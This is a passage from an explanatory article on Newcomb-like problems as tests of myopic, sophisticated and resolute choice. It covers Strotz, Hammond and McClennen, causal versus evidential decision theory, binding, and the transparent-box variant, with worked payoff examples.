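# Newcomb-like problems as tests of sophisticated and resolute choice

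## Choosing over time: myopic, sophisticated and resolute agents

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision in which the payoffs depend on an earlier prediction of the agent's choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the original puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Typically, a reliable predictor works out what someone will do and sets the rewards accordingly. The person then chooses, knowing how the predictor works. Philosophers have mostly used these problems to compare theories of how to value an act. The problems also bear on a question economists took up in the 1950s about people who make a plan but want something different when the time comes to carry it out.

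Writers on choice over time distinguish three kinds of agent. A myopic agent takes what looks best now without asking what it will do at later choice points. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices by working backwards from the last one, then chooses the best plan that it will actually carry out. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out, even at points where it would otherwise choose differently. Newcomb-like problems are a natural test for these agents because a predictor may respond to an agent's choice long before the agent makes it.

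### Decision trees and backward induction

Economists and philosophers draw a choice over time as a decision tree. Squares mark where the agent chooses (choice nodes), circles mark where chance decides (chance nodes), and the branches end in outcomes. Lotito's literature review, *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, defines a plan as a full statement of what to choose at each later point, whatever chance does in between. A plan picks out one path and one outcome if the tree has no chance nodes. Otherwise it amounts to a gamble, with a probability for each outcome the agent might reach by following it.

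Backward induction solves such a tree from the end. One works out what the agent will choose at each of the last choice nodes and deletes the branches it will not take, so that each of those nodes stands for a known outcome or a known gamble. One then moves back a step and does the same, continuing to the first node. The remaining path is the sophisticated agent's plan. Game theorists use the same procedure for several players who move in turn, and the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra modelled the sophisticated agent in that way, as a collection of agents with one at each node.

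### A foreseen temptation

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, gives a small example with no chance nodes and no predictor. Someone likes to stream a television show during her afternoon coffee break. At the start of the break she prefers one episode to none, and none to two, because after two she will not get her work done. Once she has watched the first, she would rather watch a second than stop. After the second she returns to her original ranking and wishes that she had stopped. She foresees all of this. Suppose that she puts the following dollar values on the outcomes, which respect Thoma's rankings:

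| Outcome | Value at the start of the break | Value after the first episode |
|---|---|---|
| No episode | $6 | $5 |
| One episode | $10 | $9 |
| Two episodes | $2 | $12 |

If she is myopic, she aims for the $10 outcome and starts watching. After the first episode, she compares $12 with $9 and keeps watching. She ends up watching two episodes, an outcome she valued at $2 when she began.

If she is sophisticated, she starts from the later choice. She sees that she will then watch the second episode, so she deletes the branch on which she stops after one. Turning on the show would therefore lead to two episodes, which are worth $2 to her at present. Leaving it off is worth $6, so she leaves it off.

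If she is resolute, she decides on one episode and stops after it. She gets the outcome she valued at $10, but gives up $3 by her values when she stops.

The sophisticated result looks odd because the viewer ends with no episodes, even though at both moments she values one episode $4 more than none. Thoma compares it to paying for a commitment device: the viewer gives up the first episode to protect herself from the second, when she could have had the protection free if she were able to stop. This is the main complaint against sophisticated choice. The philosopher David Gauthier turned it into a test for resolutions. When the time comes to act on a resolution, the agent should ask whether doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. The viewer's resolution passes, because stopping is worth $9 to her by then, and without the resolution she would have watched nothing, which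 is worth $5.

Thoma does not think this settles the matter. After the first episode, the viewer most values watching both, at $12, so a procedure that has her stop is best only by her earlier values. Gauthier devised his test for cases in which each agent's preferences stay the same throughout, such as that of two farmers who could take turns helping each other with the harvest. In a temptation, the agent's preferences change, and Thoma argues that if the viewer's preferences are the only standard, nobody has shown that resisting serves them best. One possible reply is that the viewer has a deeper, more stable aim that her passing preference misrepresents. Thoma leans towards that reply, but it makes Gauthier's test unnecessary, because stopping would then be best by the stable aim alone.

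### From Strotz to McClennen

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz set out the problem for a consumer who spreads spending over time. At date τ, the consumer multiplies the satisfaction expected at date t by a weight λ(t − τ), which depends on how far off t is. Strotz proved that the consumer will confirm the original plan at every later date only if the weights fall at a constant rate, so that λ(t − τ) = k^(t − τ) for some constant k.

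A made-up case shows why. Suppose someone weights a sum d days away by 1/(1 + d) and can choose between $60 on day 10 and $100 on day 12. On day 0 the sums are worth 60/11, or about 5.5, and 100/13, or about 7.7, so the person plans to wait for the $100. On day 10 the $60 is worth its full 60 and the $100 is worth 100/3, or about 33, so the person takes the $60. If the weights instead fell by a tenth each day, the person would keep to the plan, because the $100 would be worth 81 on day 10, against 60 for the $60, and on any earlier day both figures would be smaller by the same factor.

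Strotz called people who fail to notice the problem in themselves "spendthrifts". He described two remedies for those who do notice it. One is precommitment, which includes what philosophers now call binding, or making it impossible, or no longer a matter of choice, to depart from a plan later. The other is to look for the best plan among those that one will actually follow. Strotz called this consistent planning, and the economist Peter Hammond renamed it sophisticated choice in 1976. Strotz rejected a third remedy, keeping to a plan merely because it was best when viewed from an earlier date, as not rational.

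Hammond generalized the problem from consumer theory to any decision tree in which preferences reverse. His example is a person who would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to take it, and would least like to become an addict. Once the person has started, addiction reverses the preference for stopping. A myopic person becomes an addict, a sophisticated person never starts, and a resolute person takes the drug and stops in time, although Hammond considered only the first two. Resolute choice assumes that agents can act against their preferences at the time. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, describes the potential addict as unable to stop after starting, and such a person has no resolute option.

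Lotito, like many others, uses "myopic" and "naive" for the same agent, but the economist John Hey and a co-author treat them as separate types in an experiment.

### When tastes stay the same

The philosopher Edward McClennen named resolute choice and gave it its fullest defence in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The agents he considers need not have changing tastes. In the book's chapter *Connections* (dated 2012 in the online edition), he presents resolute choice as the solution to a problem facing agents whose way of evaluating gambles does not fit expected utility theory. That theory tells an agent to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest sum.

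Lotito works through one of McClennen's trees, with money amounts that go back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. At the first node the agent can go down and receive a gamble with a 34 per cent chance of $2,401 and a 66 per cent chance of $1. If it goes up instead, it has a 66 per cent chance of getting nothing and a 34 per cent chance of reaching a second choice, between $2,400 for certain and a bet that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing.

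Going up and then taking the bet gives a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, since 34/100 × 33/34 = 33/100. Going up and then taking the certain money gives a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Suppose that the agent would choose the certain $2,400 over the risky bet if someone offered it just those two, but likes a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 better than a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, and better than the gamble it gets by going down. Researchers know this pattern as the common ratio effect, and it conflicts with expected utility. Write u for utility. A preference for the certain money means that

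u($2,400) > 33/34 · u($2,500) + 1/34 · u($0).

Multiplying both sides by 34/100 and adding 66/100 · u($0) gives

34/100 · u($2,400) + 66/100 · u($0) > 33/100 · u($2,500) + 67/100 · u($0),

which is a preference for the 34 per cent chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities allows both preferences at once.

The myopic agent goes up, intending to take the bet, but if it reaches the second choice, it takes the certain $2,400 instead. In effect, it has accepted a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and otherwise nothing, although going down would have given it the same gamble with a dollar more in either event. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would switch, so it goes down. The resolute agent goes up and takes the bet if it gets the chance, so it ends with the gamble it liked best at the start.

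An agent who follows expected utility and whose tastes do not change does not have this problem. Etchart-Vincent points out that even a myopic agent of this kind will stick to its original plan if it combines the probabilities of successive gambles in the ordinary way, because the best choice at each step is then also best for the plan as a whole. Apart from ties, myopic, sophisticated and resolute agents then all choose the same way. An ordinary decision tree therefore separates them only when another factor is present, such as a shift in tastes or an attitude to risk that expected utility theory rules out.

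### Dynamic consistency and separability

McClennen compared the three agents by the principles they respect. Dynamic consistency requires that the acts an agent would choose at each point along the way match the plan it would choose at the outset. Separability, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. To test for separability, one presents the part of the tree that the agent can still reach as a new problem. An agent that respects separability makes the same choice there as in the original tree.

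McClennen also asks whether it matters that the agent must carry out a plan step by step. Imagine a machine that takes a single instruction at the start and then performs every later choice. If the agent would select the same plan with the machine as without it, its choices satisfy what McClennen calls normal-form/extensive-form coincidence. In Lotito's account of his scheme, each kind of agent gives up exactly one of the principles when they conflict:

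| Agent | Dynamic consistency | Decision-tree separability | Same plan with or without the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Rejects | Keeps | Keeps |
| Sophisticated | Keeps | Keeps | Rejects |
| Resolute | Keeps | Rejects | Keeps |

If the television viewer is a sophisticated agent, she would gladly use a device that switched the set off after one episode, and without it she watches nothing. If she is a resolute agent, she doesn't need the device, because she resolves to watch one episode and then stops. Stopping violates separability, because she would watch another episode if she faced the same choice without having made a resolution.

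McClennen, Sylvester Kollin and Etchart-Vincent describe the sophisticated agent's behaviour in the same way but disagree about whether to call it dynamically consistent. McClennen calls the agent consistent because it adopts only plans that it will follow, and Kollin uses the term in the same way in comments on the online forum LessWrong. Etchart-Vincent applies a stricter test, comparing what the agent does with what it would have done had it made all its decisions at the start. On that test, the viewer who watches nothing is inconsistent, because the plan she ranked highest was to watch one episode.

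Separability is important in the wider debate over expected utility theory. Hammond argued that agents who depart from the theory fall into dynamic inconsistency, and took this as a reason to accept it. McClennen broke the argument into its premises and showed that his principles together entail two of the theory's central axioms. Anyone who rejects the axioms must therefore reject at least one of the principles, and McClennen rejected separability on practical grounds. In the money tree, the myopic agent loses a dollar and the sophisticated agent passes up its favourite gamble, while the resolute agent loses nothing, judged by its initial preferences.

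Critics of resolute choice object that plans have no authority of their own. As Thoma puts the worry, an agent who keeps to an old plan against its present preferences seems to obey the "dead hand of the past". Gustafsson similarly argues that options that were open earlier but no longer are should not concern the agent now. Kollin's impression is that most philosophers find resolute choice irrational, or do not think that it makes sense as a rule based on preference. However, according to Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction*, McClennen called for resolve only when both the earlier and the later self gain from it. The television viewer meets that condition if the alternative is to watch nothing, since the viewer prefers one episode to none at both moments.

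### Two readings of resolute choice

McClennen's text leaves some doubt about what goes on in a resolute agent. Kollin finds two ideas in it and thinks one can hold without the other.

One idea is a capacity for inner commitment. The agent makes a resolution, finds at a later node that it would rather do something else, and acts on the resolution anyway. Lotito's summaries mostly follow this idea, describing an agent who intentionally makes a choice it disprefers. The other idea is sensitivity to the earlier part of the tree. The agent judges its options at a later node as parts of the whole gamble it started with, and it need not act against any preference it has at that node. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina built a model of this sort, in which a risk the agent has run and survived still counts in its evaluation. At the second choice in the money tree, Machina's agent still compares a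 33 per cent chance of $2,500 with a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, so it prefers the risky bet. Lotito regards Machina's agent and McClennen's as the same kind of agent, and they do make the same choices in that tree.

The two readings of resolute choice have different implications for someone who reaches the middle of a decision tree without having made a plan. If resolute choice is a matter of inner commitment, she has no resolution to keep. If it is a matter of sensitivity to the tree, she can still ask which plan would have been best at the beginning and do her part in it. Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, points to a footnote in which McClennen allows for this. He suggests that even an agent who made no resolution may treat as relevant what it would have resolved had it considered the matter. Piper goes further and argues that resolute choice can be justified even where it does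 not maximise utility, a conclusion McClennen resisted because he rested his case on practical advantage.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

The trees so far gave values or probabilities, and we did not need to consider whether an act was also evidence of something else. This matters in Newcomb-like problems because an accurate prediction makes the agent's choice strong evidence of what the predictor did earlier. Two theories of expected utility treat this evidence differently.

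Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act that is the best news. It weights each possible state of the world s by its probability conditional on the act a:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s).

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences:

U(a) = Σₛ Pₐ(s) · u(a, s).

Here Pₐ(s) is the probability of s under the causal supposition that the agent does a. This means imagining that the agent does a while keeping the probability of everything the act cannot influence unchanged. If the act has no influence on the state, Pₐ(s) equals P(s).

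In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a certain gene causes both a fatal disease and a liking for cigarettes. Half of all people carry the gene, but the share is 80 per cent among those who choose to smoke and 20 per cent among those who abstain. Smoking adds 10 units of utility, the disease subtracts 100, and everyone with the gene gets the disease. Under EDT, smoking has the value 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70 and abstaining has the value −0.2 × 100 = −20, so one should abstain. Under CDT, the chance of having the gene is 50 per cent whatever one does, so smoking is worth 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining −50, and one should smoke. The theories differ over whether an act should count as worse because it is evidence of something bad that it cannot cause, not over the facts of the case.

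CDT and EDT determine how much an option is worth, without reference to time. The three ways of choosing determine which options to compare at each point, so each can be combined with either theory. A sophisticated CDT agent applies the causal formula at the last choice node, rules out the options it would not choose there, and works backward. A resolute EDT agent applies the evidential formula to whole plans at the outset and then carries out the best one. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses how the philosopher Arif Ahmed applies both the myopic and the sophisticated approach to a two-stage case, in which the agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem and then must bet on whether the predictor foresaw its choice. Schwarz adds that almost everyone finds the sophisticated approach more reasonable. Kollin notes that resolute choice, taken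 as a rule, does not specify how to value options. It requires the agent to rank plans in the tree as it would in a single choice at the start, and to be dynamically consistent, but the ranking need not follow expected utility.

If a sophisticated CDT agent does badly in some decision tree, the fault may lie with CDT, with sophisticated choice, or with the combination of the two. To find out which, one has to test other combinations of decision theory and approach to choice over time in the same tree.

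### What a predictor adds

In the trees above, a plan benefits the agent only if she carries it out. Deciding to stop after one episode gets the viewer nothing unless she stops. But a predictor can reward a plan before the agent carries it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays someone if they intend tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. The money arrives hours before they are due to drink, and when that time comes, drinking would only make them ill for a day.

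A structure like this can separate the sophisticated from the resolute agent even when both have stable tastes and follow expected utility. Schwarz considers ideally rational agents whose basic desires do not change, and finds that under some forms of CDT a plan can still be rational to choose as a whole but irrational to carry out. Thoma's objection to resolutions, that the standard shifts between the plan and the act, does not apply to such agents. If they can bind themselves before the prediction, they should, and Schwarz calls this uncontroversial for Newcomb's problem. The disagreement is about agents that cannot bind themselves. A sophisticated CDT agent that foresees it will refuse to make the sacrifice the plan requires has to expect the predictor to foresee this too and withhold the reward. A resolute agent can get the reward if it will in fact make the sacrifice afterwards. An EDT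 agent may not need resolve as long as it has not yet learned what the predictor did, because until then making the sacrifice is still evidence that it will get the reward.

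## Newcomb's problem with a choice before the prediction

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks the reader to imagine a being that predicts people's choices extremely well. As far as the reader knows, it has never been wrong about the reader's choices, and it has often been right about other people's choices in the situation he goes on to describe.

The agent faces a transparent box and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that she would one-box, and nothing if it predicted that she would two-box. She knows all of this, and nothing she does now can change what the boxes hold.

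| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two principles in Nozick's title are dominance and the maximization of expected utility, and they seem to give opposite answers here.

### The two arguments

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, set out the dominance argument from the agent's point of view. Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the opaque box holds the million, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is empty. She gets $1,000 more either way, so she should take both.

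This kind of reasoning fails when the agent can influence which of the two situations she is in. Spencer and Wells give the example of an extortionist who will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether the windshield ends up broken or intact, she would rather have kept the $10. But she should pay, because refusing will cause the damage, and a new windshield costs $1,000. The agent in Newcomb's problem has no such influence, because the predictor has already filled the boxes. CDT therefore supports the dominance argument. If she thinks the opaque box holds the million with probability p, then

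U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more under CDT, whatever p is.

Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but on grounds other than dominance, which they think does not establish it even when the agent has no influence over what the boxes contain. In one of their cases, the agent can take an envelope holding $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor put the whole $100 in B if it expected her to take A, the whole $100 in A if it expected her to take B, and $50 in each if it expected her to take the envelope. Since the boxes always total $100, under CDT at least one of them has an expected value of $50 or more, and the agent should never take the envelope. Yet people who take a box usually find it empty, and Spencer and Wells hold that a rational agent takes the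 envelope.

The expected-value argument treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. Let R be the predictor's accuracy. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defines this as the probability of a correct prediction, and assumes it is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. Under EDT,

V(one box) = 1,000,000R

V(both boxes) = 1,000R + 1,001,000(1 − R) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R.

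One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, that is, when R is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

The threshold is so low that EDT and CDT recommend different choices even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Neal uses this to argue that someone could stage a Newcomb problem with existing technology, by using statistical patterns in what people of different backgrounds choose. He thinks participants in such an experiment should take both boxes, but notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one.

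### Why a single choice is not enough

The standard problem separates CDT from EDT but not sophisticated from resolute choice, because its decision tree has one choice node and every plan consists of a single act. A sophisticated CDT agent has no later choices to predict and takes both boxes. Taking both is also the best plan for a resolute CDT agent, and a myopic CDT agent does the same. All three kinds of EDT agent take one box.

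This depends on when the agent deliberates. Neal points out that she must have ample time to deliberate after the predictor has filled the boxes, because any deliberation before then might influence the prediction. Many people who favour one-boxing seem to be thinking of deliberation before the prediction. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught used EDT's reasoning. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the predictor puts the million in. Schwarz finds this argument most convincing when the agent knows about the problem before the prediction, a version in which she has an extra choice to make.

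### Adding an earlier choice

Suppose the agent hears about the arrangement on Monday. The predictor will examine her and fill the boxes on Tuesday, and she will choose on Wednesday. The predictor is 99 per cent accurate whichever choice she ends up making, even with people who try to trick it. She would make the most money by convincing the predictor that she will take one box and then taking both, but 99 out of 100 people who end up taking both boxes find the opaque one empty.

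On Monday, all parties agree that the best plan is to take one box. The prediction has not yet been made, and it will depend on what the agent is like on Tuesday. A plan that she adopts now and will really carry out therefore causally influences what goes into the box. Under both CDT and EDT, the plan to take one box is worth $990,000 on Monday and the plan to take both is worth $11,000.

By Wednesday, the CDT ranking has reversed, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. The agent still wants only money, and she has not seen inside the opaque box. The ranking changes because she can no longer influence the prediction, whereas the television viewer's ranking changed because her tastes changed.

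A sophisticated CDT agent works backward from Wednesday. She sees that she will take both boxes, so she deletes the one-box branch and expects $11,000. If someone offers her a way of binding herself on Monday, such as a device that will lock the transparent box, she can expect $990,000 minus the price. She should therefore pay anything up to

$990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000.

For a predictor of accuracy R, the most she should pay is the difference between the two plans:

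1,000,000R − (1,001,000 − 1,000,000R) = 2,000,000R − 1,001,000.

The gain from binding is $199,000 at 60 per cent accuracy and falls to zero at 50.05 per cent. A sophisticated CDT agent therefore gains from binding at exactly the levels of accuracy at which an EDT agent takes one box.

A resolute CDT agent needs no device. She adopts the one-box plan on Monday and leaves the $1,000 behind on Wednesday, although taking it would then cause a better outcome. Her resolution passes Gauthier's test, since people who make and keep it can expect $979,000 more than people who never make it. A myopic CDT agent also plans on Monday to take one box, but she sees no reason to pay to bind herself, and on Wednesday she takes both.

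An EDT agent needs neither binding nor resolve, because on Wednesday she still does not know what the opaque box holds.

| Agent | What she does on Wednesday | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic CDT | Takes both boxes | $11,000 |
| Sophisticated CDT, unable to bind herself | Takes both boxes | $11,000 |
| Sophisticated CDT, bound at a price | Takes one box | $990,000 minus the price |
| Resolute CDT | Takes one box | $990,000 |
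| EDT of any kind | Takes one box | $990,000 |

With the earlier choice added, the problem separates sophisticated from resolute choice under CDT but not under EDT.

### Who is to blame for the loss

A sophisticated CDT agent who cannot bind herself expects to get $979,000 less than a resolute one. Her defenders can say that she reasons correctly and merely lacks a useful ability. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) developed this defence for a different kind of case.

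In their main example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She likes apple, but she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns a value of 1/2 to the first piece, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on, and −10 to expulsion. Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece will not affect whether she takes any other. No single piece can turn a finite total into an infinite one, so she is better off accepting each time. She therefore takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing every piece would have left her with 0.

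Arntzenius and colleagues accept that an Eve who cannot bind herself is rationally required to take every piece. They say that a plan she remains free to revise would not help, because even if she plans to stop after a million pieces, she will still have a compelling reason to take the next one. They also reject the idea that a sequence of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is rational. They think rational agents "should welcome the capacity to bind themselves", but that agents who lack it are not irrational, even though they do badly in certain situations. Schwarz attributes to them the stronger conclusion that ideally rational agents need a capacity for binding, and says he is somewhat sympathetic to it.

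The sophisticated CDT agent in Newcomb's problem can give the same defence. On Wednesday she has as good a reason to take the second box as Eve has to take the next piece, and she would have bound herself on Monday if she could have.

Meacham states the general rule behind the defence, which he calls the Binding Principle. If a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that this was their view. He shows that the principle would also settle several other disputes, sometimes in ways that causal decision theorists would not welcome. One of these is over the argument that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply to it with cases in which EDT agents lose money, but EDT agents could avoid those losses by binding themselves in advance, so under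 the principle they would not count against EDT. CDT agents' losses would still count against CDT in a Newcomb problem where the prediction came before the agent was born, because the agent could not influence the prediction by binding themselves. The principle therefore strengthens this argument for EDT, even though Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists.

The principle would also excuse some odd behaviour. In a case Meacham takes from the philosopher Reed Richter, a man stands in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will be in the next day and will meet him there. The man is thirsty and wants to reach a city soon. Each is an hour away, and he has five hours before nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still outside. If he follows CDT, he walks towards Aleppo until he starts to think that Death is probably there, then turns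 towards Damascus until he thinks the same about Damascus. He wastes four hours going back and forth. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight to it, so according to the Binding Principle, the wasted hours don't count against CDT.

Meacham rejects the principle because a problem in which the agent can bind herself is a different problem, with extra options. How well a theory does there is irrelevant to whether it gives bad advice to someone who lacks those options. He accepts the weaker claim that a theory is not at fault for a bad result if no theory could have avoided it without binding. But some rules do avoid such results without binding, and Meacham's examples include McClennen's rule and his own cohesive decision theory. Resolute CDT is such a rule in the Newcomb problem with an earlier choice, since it leads the agent to the $990,000 plan without any binding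 device. By Meacham's standard, the loss therefore counts against sophisticated CDT, unless resolute choice is impossible or irrational for other reasons.

Binding and resolve are different abilities. Meacham distinguishes an agent who has extra acts available, each of which takes her straight to the outcome of some plan, from an agent with the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. Only binding helps an agent who obeys CDT at every choice node. If she used willpower to leave the $1,000 behind, she would be disobeying CDT at that node. A resolute CDT agent does not apply the causal formula again on Wednesday.

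In Schwarz's account, binding turns the agent's future self into something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without considering its goals or information. A bound agent therefore ends up with one box without deciding to take only one. Schwarz thinks that nobody can rationally decide to one-box, although a rational agent might one-box because of something she did earlier. If he is right, the success of bound agents shows that binding is worthwhile but doesn't support one-boxing as a choice. A resolute agent is harder for him to accommodate, because she knows on Wednesday that she could take both boxes and still leaves the $1,000 behind.

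### Hearing about the problem too late

Now suppose a resolute CDT agent was away on Monday. The predictor examined her on Tuesday without telling her why, and she first hears about the boxes on Wednesday. Her best plan under CDT is to take both, so she resolves to do that and does. The predictor has probably foreseen this, and agents like her average $11,000.

Two resolute CDT agents can therefore face the same boxes on the same day, want the same things and choose differently, because only one of them had a chance to make a plan on Monday. This clearly violates decision-tree separability, since both can still reach the same outcomes. Critics of resolute choice see this as a reason to reject the view. A defender can answer that the difference is justified, because the agent who planned on Monday helped to put the million in the box by doing so.

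That answer assumes that the agent made a plan. The latecomer made none, so on the inner-commitment reading of resolute choice she takes both boxes. On the reading that makes resolute choice sensitive to the earlier part of the tree, her choice depends on where the tree begins. If she starts the tree on Monday and asks what she would have resolved then, she takes one box. An agent who always reasons like this practises updateless choice, which means acting on the policy that was best by her earlier beliefs, whether or not she ever adopted it.

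Someone who reasons this way must also decide how far back to go. For the latecomer, Monday is early enough, because the predictor had not yet examined her. In Meacham's case, the prediction was made before the agent was born. It was already in the past whenever she could have made a plan, so the one-box plan never had the better causal consequences. A resolute CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, even if she has known about the problem all her life. An EDT agent who has not learned what the predictor did still takes only one box.

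A person who doesn't expect to face Newcomb's problem might still try to prepare for it by becoming someone who would one-box. Schwarz doubts that this is a good idea in general, since for all anyone knows she is just as likely to meet a predictor who rewards two-boxers.

### Spohn's case for one-boxing under CDT

Wolfgang Spohn was a two-boxer for decades. Two-boxers usually explain their smaller winnings by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, but Spohn eventually came to find this explanation self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that CDT, properly applied, supports one-boxing without any backward causation.

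His argument depends on separating an act from the decision that causes it. He uses "decision" to mean a whole state of mind, made up of beliefs and desires and ending in an intention. Taking one box on Wednesday comes too late to affect the prediction. But suppose the agent had already decided on Tuesday to take one box. The predictor detects her state of mind and fills the boxes accordingly, and the same state of mind later makes her take one box. The decision is then a common cause of the prediction and the act. If she evaluates decisions by their causal consequences, deciding on one box is better, because it causes the predictor to put in the million.

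Spohn illustrates this with a variant of the smoking case in which the desire to smoke, rather than a gene, causes the disease, and does so independently of smoking. Under CDT, it is then better not to have the desire, and a rational person who can shape her desires will neither want to smoke nor smoke.

The philosopher Ellery Eells had earlier proposed that a further factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. Once she knows her own beliefs and desires, learning about that factor would give her no further evidence about what she will do, and Eells concluded that she should take both boxes. He and Spohn disagree about whether the predictor responds to the decision itself or to a factor that influences it.

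For an agent who knew about the problem on Monday, Spohn's account is close to resolute choice. But Spohn requires more than an ordinary plan, because being decided, in his sense, means refusing to reconsider and not even thinking that one might. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly describe binding as making oneself someone who will follow a plan without reflection. So perhaps Spohn's agent one-boxes only in the way that Schwarz allows, by carrying out an earlier decision.

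The latecomer is a harder case for Spohn, because she seems to have made no decision before Wednesday. He suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this when she deliberates. He compares this commitment to a belief that someone holds without having considered it, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that Spohn's suggestion conflicts with the common-sense idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one. The comparison with beliefs does not resolve this objection. A person may well have a settled tendency that a predictor could detect, but if she can still change her mind on Wednesday, CDT gives her a reason to do so.

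Neal allows one situation in which CDT leads to one-boxing. He argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, as some theories of mind imply, a person looking at the boxes cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely and cares about what the real participant receives. If she is the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. Under CDT, one-boxing is then better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Neal acknowledges that this might seem to break the rules of Newcomb's problem, since her choice may come before the prediction.

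## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In the versions of Newcomb's problem discussed so far, an EDT agent takes one box because she does not know what the opaque box holds. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, describe a variant in which she takes the contents of the opaque box and learns what they are before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Later writers usually make both boxes transparent, which has the same effect, and call this the transparent Newcomb problem. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that some philosophers, including Gauthier, instead use "transparency" to mean that others can predict the agent.

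### Choosing with the money in view

Suppose the agent sees $1,000,000 in the second box. Under CDT nothing has changed, and taking both boxes still gets her $1,000 more. Under EDT, taking one box used to be good news about the contents of the other. Now she can see the contents, so neither act is news about them. The probability that the box holds the million is 1 whichever act she considers, and therefore

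V(one box, given that she sees the million) = $1,000,000

V(both boxes, given that she sees the million) = $1,001,000.

If she sees an empty box, taking only that box is worth nothing and taking both is worth $1,000. Under either theory, she should take both boxes whatever she sees.

The EDT calculation requires a predictor who can make mistakes. If the predictor were infallible, nobody could see a full box and take both. EDT could not assign that act a value, because one cannot condition on an event with probability zero. The Arbital article *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* therefore gives the predictor a small chance of error. An agent who imagines taking both boxes then concludes that the predictor was wrong about her, rather than that she is wrong about seeing the money.

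CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, so a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time leaves the second box empty for 99 out of 100 of them. They receive $11,000 on average, the same as people who take both boxes in the original problem.

### Four policies

The agent now chooses after seeing whether the second box is full or empty, so a complete plan has to cover both cases. She can take one box either way, take both either way, take both only if the second box is full, or take both only if it is empty.

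Arbital notes that no predictor could follow the obvious rule for every possible agent, which is to put in the million if and only if the agent will take one box. Suppose an agent would take both boxes if the second were full and only one if it were empty. The predictor then breaks the rule whether it fills the second box or leaves it empty. With the reverse policy, one box if full and both if empty, either choice follows the rule, so the rule does not settle what to put in the box.

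The usual solution is to make the prediction conditional. The predictor fills the box if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) both define the problem in this way. One could equally base the rule on what she would do on seeing the box empty. With a predictor who makes no mistakes, the two rules give these results:

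| Policy | Rule based on a full box | Rule based on an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One box whatever she sees | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes whatever she sees | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |

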